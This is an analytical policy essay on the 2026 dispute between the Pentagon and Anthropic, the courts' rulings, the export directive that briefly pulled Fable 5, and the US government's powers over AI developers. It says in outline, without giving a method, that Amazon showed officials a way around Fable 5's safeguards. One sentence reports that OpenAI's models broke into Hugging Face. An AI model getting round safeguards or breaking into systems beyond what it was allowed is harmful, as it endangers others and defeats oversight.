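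Many contractors dropped Claude before the details of the ban were settled. A partner at J2 Ventures, an investment firm, said ten of its companies had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. He said companies with large defence contracts read such requirements very strictly. Lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer think it has to be decided case by case whether the ban covers a contractor's own administrative work, which gives a cautious company another reason to drop Claude altogether.

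The Pentagon itself was slower to remove Claude. The Iran war began at the end of February, and CNBC reported that the department used Claude to support operations there after the talks had collapsed. Amodei said in early March that Anthropic's top priority was to keep American forces from losing important tools during major combat. So the Pentagon never faced the sudden cut-off that would have shown how sensitive it was to losing Claude.

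In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend one of the designations while the case went on. It said a suspension would prolong the military's dealings with "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services" during a war. The word "critical" supports the view that the Pentagon was relying heavily on Claude, but the court used it while explaining why the military should be free to stop dealing with the vendor.

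Anthropic knew little about how the military was using its model. Amodei told Bloomberg in June that the company didn't know whether Claude had played a part in a US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Amnesty International says killed 156 people. He added that such a use would not have broken either of the company's two limits. A developer in this position can write conditions into a contract but has trouble finding out whether the customer keeps them. It can rely on the model's training, which makes Claude refuse certain requests even when nobody at Anthropic is watching. The courts later spent much of their time on these refusals.

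### Seven months to replace it

| Date in 2026 | Days after the 3 March determination | Progress | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June | 97 | The Pentagon is still testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models for classified systems | Tech Times |
| 15 June | 104 | It says that at least two-thirds of its AI workflows have moved | Fortune |
| 30 August | 180 | The removal deadline passes, if the clock started on 3 March | National Law Review |
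| 10 September | 191 | Michael says about 90 percent has moved, including all the Maven work | Vincent |
| Early October | About 215 | The department says it has ceased to use Anthropic products | MeriTalk |

The June entries come from Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) and from Fortune (2026). Michael's September estimate comes from Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), and the final statement comes from MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

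The department missed its 180-day deadline by somewhere between eleven days and about five weeks. Michael then promised that the department would finish by the end of September, and it more or less did. A delay of a few weeks is small for a government computing project, and this one happened during a war.

The June percentage counted AI workflows and the September one seems to have covered classified systems, so the two don't show whether the removal was speeding up or slowing down. A count of workflows also gives a tool that summarises memos the same weight as one that helps choose targets. In June the department was still testing replacements for its classified systems a week before it said two-thirds of the work had moved, which suggests it moved the easier work first.

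All of these figures come from the department, which was in court over the removal and wanted it to look easy. Michael says the Maven work moved "months" before September, but gives no date. He was also more guarded in November than the department's spokesperson had been in October. When CNBC asked him whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he replied that it wasn't using Claude for war activities, supply chain activities or the things Anthropic refuses to do. That answer doesn't rule out other work, and officials had remained interested in Anthropic's Mythos model throughout the dispute.

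### Who took over, and on what terms

OpenAI, Google and xAI (now SpaceXAI) already had defence contracts and had agreed to any lawful use before Hegseth announced the designation, so the designation can't have been what made them agree. xAI had become the second company approved for classified work that same week. If the talks had failed a month earlier, the Pentagon would have had no approved alternative to Claude.

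OpenAI reached an agreement for classified work within hours of the announcement, just before the war began. That morning, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he shared Anthropic's red lines. OpenAI later published part of the contract. It permits all lawful purposes, but the models may not direct autonomous weapons on their own where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. In early March, after heavy criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

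On weapons, OpenAI's contract gives it less than Anthropic wanted, because it forbids only what the rules already forbid. OpenAI says the contract fixes those rules as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon can't loosen the limit by rewriting its own policy. If that is right, OpenAI got part of what Anthropic had asked for, in wording that the Pentagon could accept while still saying that no company had a veto over lawful operations.

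By 1 May the department had agreements with eight companies for classified systems. Michael told reporters in September that relying on a single model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because the supplier might have fallen behind the frontier. The department now says it will never again be "single-threaded" to one provider. Having several models approved and running strengthens its bargaining position, because each supplier knows that the next replacement should take much less than seven months.

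### Whether the Pentagon lost any capability

According to Michael, it gained some. He said Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He offered no test results, and he had led the negotiations that failed. His claim is still plausible, because by the time the Pentagon finished, it could choose among models much stronger than those available in February, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had come close to Anthropic's best model at cyber operations in British tests that spring.

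An unnamed official gave Vincent a less positive account, saying that work that takes four hours on government systems takes 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. The official was complaining about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, and in particular about being unable to build agents there or connect a model to an email inbox. Other users may have had more freedom, since the department was training sailors to build AI agents in July. The official's complaints are about what the platform lets people do with a model, not which model it offers, so the time difference can't simply be attributed to losing Claude.

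The cost of the switch is harder to judge, because the department reported its progress in percentages, not in money or staff time. Engineers had to reconnect each system and security officials had to approve each new model, during a war when both had other work to do. The 90 in the example with invented figures stands for these costs. The Pentagon bore costs of this kind but largely avoided the 195, because it kept using Claude during the switch.

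### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, because Hegseth had relied on two statutes that Congress assigned to different judges.

In San Francisco, District Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The statute in her case, section 3252 of the law on the armed forces, defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin held that a company openly enforcing limits in its contract did not pose that danger. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which violates the First Amendment to the US Constitution. In March she had quoted a complaint in the department's records about Anthropic's "hostile manner through the press". Her August ruling also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from any business with Anthropic, according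 to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under this Act by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic had manipulated Claude's design by training it to refuse certain tasks. In his view the Act concerns what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever its reasons, so the government didn't have to show malice.

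Katsas then concluded that the department could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" built on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed, as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Claude had refused some tasks that government users gave it, though Anthropic later resolved these problems. Anthropic and the department had also argued over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation.

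Anthropic pointed out that the department kept using Claude after calling it dangerous. The majority replied that this use was limited, which Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds hard to reconcile with the facts. The reports from the Iran war, if accurate, also cast doubt on the majority's claim. But an agency can distrust a supplier and still need a few months to leave, so the continued use is better evidence that the department was sensitive to losing Claude than that it was lying about the risk.

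The two courts also disagreed about Hegseth's motive. Lin found that he wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit found no causal link between the company's statements about AI and his actions against it, since he acted after Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had passed the Act to guard against threats such as foreign sabotage. Under the majority's reading, she thought, a contractor must accept the Secretary's demands or risk being officially designated a security threat. Her point also applies to OpenAI and Google, which replaced Anthropic. They too train their models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reasoning they also "manipulate" their models. The government must still find a significant risk and rule out milder measures before designating a company, but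 the majority deferred heavily to Hegseth on both. The ruling therefore gives the Pentagon more leverage over all of its remaining suppliers.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider. It argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every contractor, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that the Act requires. It also says that the ruling conflicts with the court's own due process decisions and that the judges ignored plain evidence of retaliation. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no question broad enough for the full court (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer gives this one better odds than most because of the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling.

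Winning would free contractors to use Claude in defence work and remove a damaging designation. It would probably not restore the lost business with the Pentagon itself, which can decline to buy Claude without a designation.

### What the punishment cost Anthropic

Government contracts bring in less than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue, according to the company's prospectus as reported in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year at the end of October, so its government contracts were worth less than about $810 million a year.

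Anthropic says that the designation cost it far more than that, billions of dollars in lost business. It made this estimate in a lawsuit, where a large figure helps its case. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company gave investors a similar but vaguer warning, that customers might delay purchases, forgo them or demand extra protections in their contracts. The J2 companies show that some of this did happen. Even so, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier. It may have lost billions and still grown about as fast as it could find computers to serve its customers.

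Hegseth's broadest threat, an order that no contractor could do business with Anthropic, could have done much more damage. Amazon owns nearly 15 percent of Anthropic's shares and Google about 13 percent, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. Both companies sell Anthropic computing power, and both are military contractors. If enforced, the order would have made them choose between the Pentagon and one of their largest customers. The designation that survived in Washington covers only defence work. Anthropic came through the year partly because it needed the Pentagon so little, and partly because Judge Lin blocked the government's strongest measure.

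On 19 November Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) compares this with the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June. Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft and others bought another $26 billion of shares privately. The $107.3 billion total is more than 500 times the maximum value of the Pentagon contract that Anthropic lost.

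Reported valuations of Anthropic range from under $1.3 trillion to about $2 trillion, depending on which share price they use and whether they count shares that employees are due to receive. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* includes employees' options and restricted shares, and gives $1.5 trillion at the offer price and $1.75 trillion at the close. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) gives closing values of $1.3 trillion for existing shares alone and $1.8 trillion with employees' shares included. Adevărul's figure of $1.27 trillion matches the value for existing shares alone. These values imply about 13 billion existing shares and 18 billion in all, from which the other valuations can be calculated.

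| Share price on 19 November | Existing shares only | With employees' options and restricted shares |
|---|---|---|
| $83 (offer price) | $1.1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| $111.50 (opening) | $1.5 trillion | $2.0 trillion |
| $97.17 (close) | $1.3 trillion | $1.75 trillion |

The "almost $2 trillion" mentioned in Michael's interview the next morning was the company's value at the opening price, which lasted only briefly. By the time of the interview, the shares were trading at about $88. Most of the fall had come the day before, though Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, complained that the Pentagon had picked a bad day to attack the company on television.

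The share sale shows that Anthropic could do without the Pentagon, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the reverse is true. It also doesn't prove that the designation did no harm. Prospective buyers had valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October and at $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion a month later, after a company briefing on its finances and a sharp fall in technology shares. With swings that large, nobody can isolate the effect of a court ruling in September.

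### How far the case reaches

People who think states have more leverage than AI companies can point out that the Pentagon replaced a leading supplier within the year, in wartime and with no known failure, and that an appeals court approved. Those who disagree can answer that the Pentagon needed Claude through much of a war, missed its deadline, and replaced Claude only with the help of other frontier developers, and that the company it had punished went on to raise a record sum.

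I see little conflict between these two accounts. The Pentagon was probably quite sensitive to losing Claude, which is why it allowed itself 180 days, but not very vulnerable, because its users reportedly like the replacement models at least as well. By the definition above, it depended on Anthropic for about seven months. Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer, but it kept the two limits it had set out to protect, and the Pentagon kept its rule about lawful use.

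Losing a model might do more harm to another government, or to the same one in five years. The Pentagon had used Claude for less than a year when Hegseth acted, so its staff and systems had had little time to become dependent on it. Several rivals were about as good. Anthropic also kept serving the military throughout, whereas a developer that wanted to do harm, or was acting on a foreign government's orders, could stop overnight. A state that depended on a foreign developer would find the nearest equivalents of OpenAI, Google and xAI all under the same foreign jurisdiction as the company it was trying to leave. Some of the Pentagon's systems may also have worked worse in the spring without this becoming public, since the people who noticed were probably not free to say so.

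The case also doesn't show what would have happened if OpenAI, Google and xAI had refused to go further than Anthropic did. Altman had said publicly that he shared Anthropic's limits. If all three companies had refused, the Pentagon would have had to accept the two limits, fight a war with a weaker model, or find a law that let it force one of the companies to comply.

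## What a developer's own government can force it to do

The Pentagon never had to find such a law, because other developers accepted its terms. Some people think the existence of such laws already makes the government stronger, and that a developer has leverage only until officials lose patience. A frontier developer can turn down a contract, but the US government can jail people, seize data centres and stop goods at the border. American developers have their offices, most of their staff and most of their computers on its territory.

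This argument is strong when the government wants to stop something, but much weaker when it wants the company to make something. The government can use its legal powers as threats in bargaining, and it carried out one such threat in June 2026.

### The June export directive

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring the company to get a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Officials call this an "is informed" letter, and it lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, without publishing a rule or asking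 for comments. BIS had used the same tool to restrict Nvidia's chip sales to China.

Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and serving a single foreign user would have broken the order. So it switched both models off for everyone, including American customers, which was a much wider shutdown than the government had ordered.

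The two sides disagree about what had gone wrong, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, had reportedly shown officials a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He described the bypass as enabling "the operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said that the bypass was narrow and had uncovered a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about.

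To support its case, Anthropic (2026) later listed eight other models that it said could produce the same demonstration, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the order couldn't have kept this technique from foreigners. But a demonstration that weaker models can repeat doesn't show how much more someone could have got out of Fable 5 with the same bypass, and officials may have worried about that.

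The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities, and Defense Secretary Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Both facts make the order look partly like a continuation of the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. But InfoQ (2026) quotes Sacks as hoping that the company would fix the problem and that Fable would return to general release "as soon as possible".

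The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June Lutnick signed a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic could then supply that model to a set of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The letter left the restriction on Fable 5, the more heavily safeguarded version, in place, so that model remained unavailable for longer.

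Meanwhile Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier to detect and block the behaviour Amazon had reported. The federal testing centre CAISI tried to break it before deployment, according to the security company Paubox. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*. Four weeks earlier, the president had signed an order stating that it did not authorise a licensing system for AI models.

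Anthropic has since updated its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality, presumably so that it could obey such an order without a total shutdown. This would spare American customers next time, but it would also make an order easier for the US government to issue, because only foreigners would lose access.

### Whether the directive was lawful

Commerce relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations covers items that might be diverted to military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported abilities give some reason to fear such a diversion, but they know of no precedent for using section 744.22(b) to require a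 licence for every foreign person in the world.

A bigger difficulty is whether using a model counts as an export at all. The regulations treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. An engineer who can copy Fable 5's weights plainly has the technology, but a customer who types a question and reads the answer never sees the weights. BIS said in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to some remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law was insufficient.

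Commerce could answer that access can allow copying. A rival can send a model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this is enough to make access an export. Under the regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program isn't a deemed export, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

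Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government, which is that some of a model's answers, such as working instructions for a cyber weapon, might themselves be controlled technology. But the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not name any such answers.

No court is publicly known to have ruled on the export restriction. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the restriction a week later, which may have left the court little to decide. Anthropic didn't sue, perhaps because it expected a court to be no faster than a settlement. When it sued over the supply chain risk designation, it took 17 days to win a temporary block, and the export restriction lasted 18 days. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from the general law that companies use to challenge federal agencies, so a challenger has to show that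 Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

Commerce has since written a rule about remote access, but it concerns chips. Since 19 November it has required a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives companies based in China, or in certain other restricted countries, more than a set amount of computing power. I estimate that amount at about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. BIS attached the licence requirement to the chips and their use, so it did not have to argue that logging in to a computer is an export. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that chips already installed abroad can also come under the rule if their use changes.

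The same rule formally cancelled the Biden administration's control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Trump administration had already said it would not enforce that control. Commerce therefore ended the year without a published export control on frontier models. If Commerce wants to restrict another model, it will probably have to send another letter or write a new rule.

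### Early access and the choice of first users

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, had already set up a gentler process. Under it, the government asks for up to 30 days with a new model, instead of the 90 it would have been given under a draft Trump abandoned in May. The National Security Agency sets a classified threshold for which models count as "covered", and agencies help the developer choose the "trusted partners" who get a covered model first, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that officials finalised the detailed framework in August but had not published it by September.

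OpenAI followed much the same procedure before the framework existed. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, it said it had previewed GPT-5.6 to the government. At the government's request, it said, it would first release the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step towards broader release within weeks. Sobhan (2026) also describes the government's request in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

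OpenAI was legally free to refuse the request. But it had just seen Commerce take its main rival's best models off the market in an evening, after what Sacks described as a refused request. Commerce didn't need to threaten OpenAI for it to consider that the same could happen to its own models. The executive order alone might have produced the same cooperation, but nobody can now tell, because OpenAI cooperated after Commerce had acted against its rival.

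CNBC reported on 17 July that the White House was choosing who received new models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), which retells the story, says the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak now needed government approval. A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that government testing was voluntary and that companies decided when and how widely to release their models, according to Income Magazine's *Casa Albă îşi extinde controlul asupra accesului la cele mai avansate modele*.

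These accounts differ less than they appear to. The executive order gives agencies a part in choosing partners, and OpenAI had confirmed that it shared its list. An official who objects to a name on that list is formally giving advice, but after what happened in June, a company may treat it as an instruction. It remains unproven that officials have removed anyone from the list.

The White House launched Gold Eagle on 14 July as a clearing house for software flaws. Banks, utilities and AI companies share what their models find, so that they don't all scan for the same flaws, and engineers from industry and government confirm the flaws and fix the most urgent first (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon run it. One of CNBC's sources also said that Gold Eagle would let the White House decide who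 may test or use the newest models, but the published plans don't support this. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* stresses that participation is voluntary and that the review of new models is a separate process. The law protecting companies that share such information was due to expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed it, and a lapse would have given them a reason to share less.

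Anthropic and OpenAI have both kept releasing models. The blogger Zvi noted in *AI #195* that by 19 November Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra. It is unclear how much say officials had over who got access to them first.

The newest body is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office and Emil Michael of the Pentagon. The Force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to recommend what the government's role should be. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers and discussed no new laws or rules.

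It did warn developers that "delayed notification" of incidents "will not be tolerated". Michael, who led the Pentagon's failed negotiations with Anthropic, is building the reporting system, so one of the company's main opponents in a contract dispute will now help decide what it must tell the government about its failures. Under its charter, the Force is to recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. At least some members of Congress want to create a new power. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported that a Democrat and a Republican introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

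### The other powers

| Power | What the government can compel | What it cannot compel | Use on AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | An immediate halt to foreign access, if the June theory holds | Any work for the government | Anthropic, June 2026 |
| Defense Production Act | Priority for government orders; information about the industry | Probably not a product the company has never sold | Reporting duties under Biden; a threat against Anthropic |
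| Procurement rules | Conditions on anyone who wants to sell to the government | A sale | Contract terms and the 2026 supply chain risk designations |
| Secrecy law | Silence about government secrets and some inventions | Disclosure, or work on a project | No public case beyond classified contracts |
| Ownership stake | Whatever rights come with the shares | Loyalty from staff | No known stake in a frontier developer |
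| Full nationalisation | Transfer of weights, computers and contracts | Continued work by the researchers | None |

The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to letting the US government force a developer to supply its AI. Under Title I, the president can make a company fill government orders ahead of other customers' orders when national defence requires it. A company that wilfully refuses commits a crime, but the maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. In February 2026 Hegseth threatened to use the Act to get Claude without Anthropic's two limits. Amodei replied that the government was contradicting itself by calling Claude both a security risk and essential to national security. Hegseth chose the security-risk designation instead of the Act, so no court tested whether the Act could be used this way.

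The Act would probably have worked better for ordering more of an existing product than for ordering a new one, because the regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic already sold ClaudeGov, so the Pentagon could have demanded more of it and faster delivery. A version of Claude retrained to accept tasks it now refuses is arguably a different product. Anthropic could also have argued that its limits on use were among its ordinary terms of sale, which a government buyer normally has to meet. The government would have answered that a supplier can't use its terms to decide how an army fights, and judges tend to defer to the president on defence.

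President Biden used another part of the Act in October 2023, when he required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. This requirement is the only known use of the Act on frontier developers, and it directly narrowed the evaluation gap. Trump cancelled Biden's order on his first day back in office, but a president could restore the requirement without a new law as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act.

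The government can ask for almost anything through procurement rules, but a seller can always refuse the contract. In the spring it proposed contract terms that would let agencies use any AI they buy for every lawful purpose. Such terms bind companies that want federal business, and the Pentagon's experience suggests that most do. A company like Anthropic, which earns less than 1 percent of its revenue from government, can afford to refuse.

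US secrecy law gives the government limited power to keep a private developer's methods secret. Officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, which doesn't include a private company's model. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can also bar patent applicants from disclosing their inventions, but developers protect their most valuable methods by keeping them secret instead of patenting them. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because US law treats information about their design as secret even if a private person worked it out. Congress could pass a similar law for AI, which would keep methods from China but also from American researchers who might improve them.

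A government's control over a company depends less on owning shares than on the rights attached to them. In August 2025 the US government took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion and accepted no board seat. Two months earlier it had obtained a single "golden share" in US Steel, which lets the president veto decisions such as closing plants. US Steel granted that share because its Japanese buyer needed the government's permission for the takeover, so the government used its power to block the deal to gain lasting influence over the company. Similarly, a Chinese state-backed investor bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in 2021 and got to name a director. An ordinary 10 percent stake in Anthropic would have cost about $130 billion at the closing price on the company's first day of trading.

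Full nationalisation would need an act of Congress. When President Truman seized the steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that he had no power to do so without authorisation from Congress. The Constitution also requires fair compensation, and at the offer price Anthropic's existing shares were worth more than a year's US defence budget. Congress nationalised the railways in the First World War, but an AI developer depends on researchers who could resign, as OpenAI's staff nearly did in 2023 over the dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman.

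### Soft nationalisation

Soft nationalisation is government control over a company's important decisions without ownership. *Soft Nationalization* (2024), by Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, predicted that the US government would take control of AI labs gradually, through a mix of existing powers. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected a fuller government project by 2027 or 2028, though he thought it might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with companies like Lockheed Martin.

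The events since June partly fit the description. The administration has stopped one model and approved its return, asked for another to be released in stages, gained a role in choosing first users, and demanded incident reports. There is no public evidence that it tells developers what to research or whom to appoint.

Supporters can point out that private investors keep paying for the chips and researchers keep working for employers they chose. Officials can also act within hours when a model proves dangerous, and reverse the decision within weeks if they were wrong. Some developers accept part of the argument. Days before the June letter, Amodei called for giving the government the power to block a model that outside assessors found too dangerous.

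He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", and the main objection to what followed is that it lacked such protection. Commerce sent a confidential letter based on disputed facts, and had published no standard that Anthropic could have met beforehand. A company in that position has a reason to please the administration on matters unrelated to safety. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use their say over trusted partners against companies that had fallen out with the administration. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under George W. Bush, called the June episode an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Under full nationalisation, Congress would at least have to vote on the money and could hold someone responsible for the results.

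I find the objection stronger than the case for the present arrangement, though it applies more to how the administration uses its power than to the power itself. A published threshold, with an independent judge of whether a model crosses it, would answer most of the objection and still let officials act the same evening.

Lockheed Martin is also a poor comparison because it gets most of its revenue from the US government, which can shape what the company builds by deciding what to buy. The government can't steer Anthropic that way, so it has relied instead on granting or withholding permission to release models.

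### The encryption precedent

The US government tried to control software through export law once before. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies could generally export only weak versions with 40-bit keys. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore produced a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else. In 1995 a French student broke a message protected by the weak version in eight days, using spare time on his institute's computers.

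Export controls on encryption failed against people who were willing to publish. Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal investigators pursued him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996. Supporters printed PGP's source code as a book, because books were exempt, and volunteers overseas scanned it back into a computer. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein argued in court that source code was speech. A district judge agreed in 1996, as did an appeals panel in 1999, though the full appeals court then decided to rehear the case. In January 2000 the government lifted most of the restrictions.

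In 1993 the US government also tried to secure access to encrypted telephone calls by promoting the Clipper chip, which would encrypt calls while the government kept a copy of the keys. Use was voluntary, but officials hoped that government purchases and easier export rules would make the chip standard. Hardly anyone bought it, and a researcher at AT&T found a flaw in it within a year.

Closed AI models are much easier to control than encryption was. PGP fitted on a floppy disk and worked without its author, while Fable 5 runs on computers that Anthropic rents and can switch off. Open-weight models are closer to PGP, because American export law can't bring Kimi K3 back once Moonshot has published it. Every restriction on American models also gives foreign customers another reason to use Kimi K3. In the 1990s, American software companies similarly complained that export controls were losing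 them sales to foreign encryption. Those controls failed to contain strong encryption, but they delayed its spread to ordinary users by keeping weak encryption in common products for years.

Courts may hear Bernstein's argument again. Legion argued in its lawsuit that a model's outputs are informational materials, which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions. That case would be harder to win than Bernstein's, because he wanted to publish something he had written, while Legion wanted a service from someone else.

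### Forbidding and obtaining

The June restriction shows that a government can get some concessions from developers by restricting what they can do. Within three weeks, Anthropic had built a new filter to get its model back. OpenAI gave officials an early look and a list of names. All of these were easy for the companies to provide and for the government to check.

Even if Congress gave the president clear authority to order a developer to build a better model, the developer's staff might dislike its purpose. If the model then arrived late or performed badly, officials would struggle to tell reluctance from ordinary failure, since most of what a frontier lab tries fails anyway. They could replace the managers but couldn't make researchers stay, because the Constitution bans forced labour, and many foreign researchers could take their skills to another country. The June letter barred Anthropic's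 foreign staff from the models they worked on, and Rozenshtein noted at the time that it might have shut out people needed for the repair.

A government that wants to lead in AI also loses ground when it bans models. Clayton said in October that "the risk of not being first is high", according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). Every week that an American model is off the market gives Chinese developers time to catch up, and Kimi K3 came out about two weeks after Fable 5 returned. A three-week ban on one company did the United States little harm, since GPT-5.5 and other models were still on sale. A year-long ban on every frontier developer would protect the country from their models' dangers but also deprive it of the models it wants for its own defence.

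The Pentagon faced the same limit with Anthropic. It could bar Claude from its systems, but that didn't make Anthropic provide Claude on the terms the Pentagon had asked for.

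## How governments seek preferred access to the strongest models

A dependent state can't order a foreign developer to hand over a model, as an American administration might try to do with an American developer, so it has to ask. It usually asks for preferred access, which means earlier, fuller or less restricted use of a model than the public gets.

A ministry that subscribes to Claude Fable 5 is buying a service that any company can buy. Testing access, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has, lets officials examine a model and report on it. Preferred access lets a government use the model for its own work. For example, its cyber agency could scan hospital software for flaws before attackers have a comparable tool. That head start may be short. In June, Semafor's *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos model to bolster bloc’s cybersecurity* described Chinese open models as less than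 12 months behind.

### How developers choose the first users

Most of the first 50 or so partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing were American. They included Microsoft, Apple, the bank JPMorgan and the security company CrowdStrike. US government agencies also had early access, as heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says the first partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. The company then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Most provide critical infrastructure, such as power, water and healthcare, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first.

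Anthropic did not name the new partners or their countries, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure*. A country's water company might therefore have Mythos while its cyber agency does not. Confirming and repairing flaws is now the slow part of the work, according to the same article, so a state with few engineers would gain less from early access than a well-staffed one.

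According to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said he was interested in offering Mythos to US-allied governments to defend democracies. But he warned against using it undemocratically or against a country's own citizens. Anthropic would have trouble enforcing those limits. It didn't know how the Pentagon was using Claude in Iran, and it would probably know even less about how a foreign intelligence service was using Mythos.

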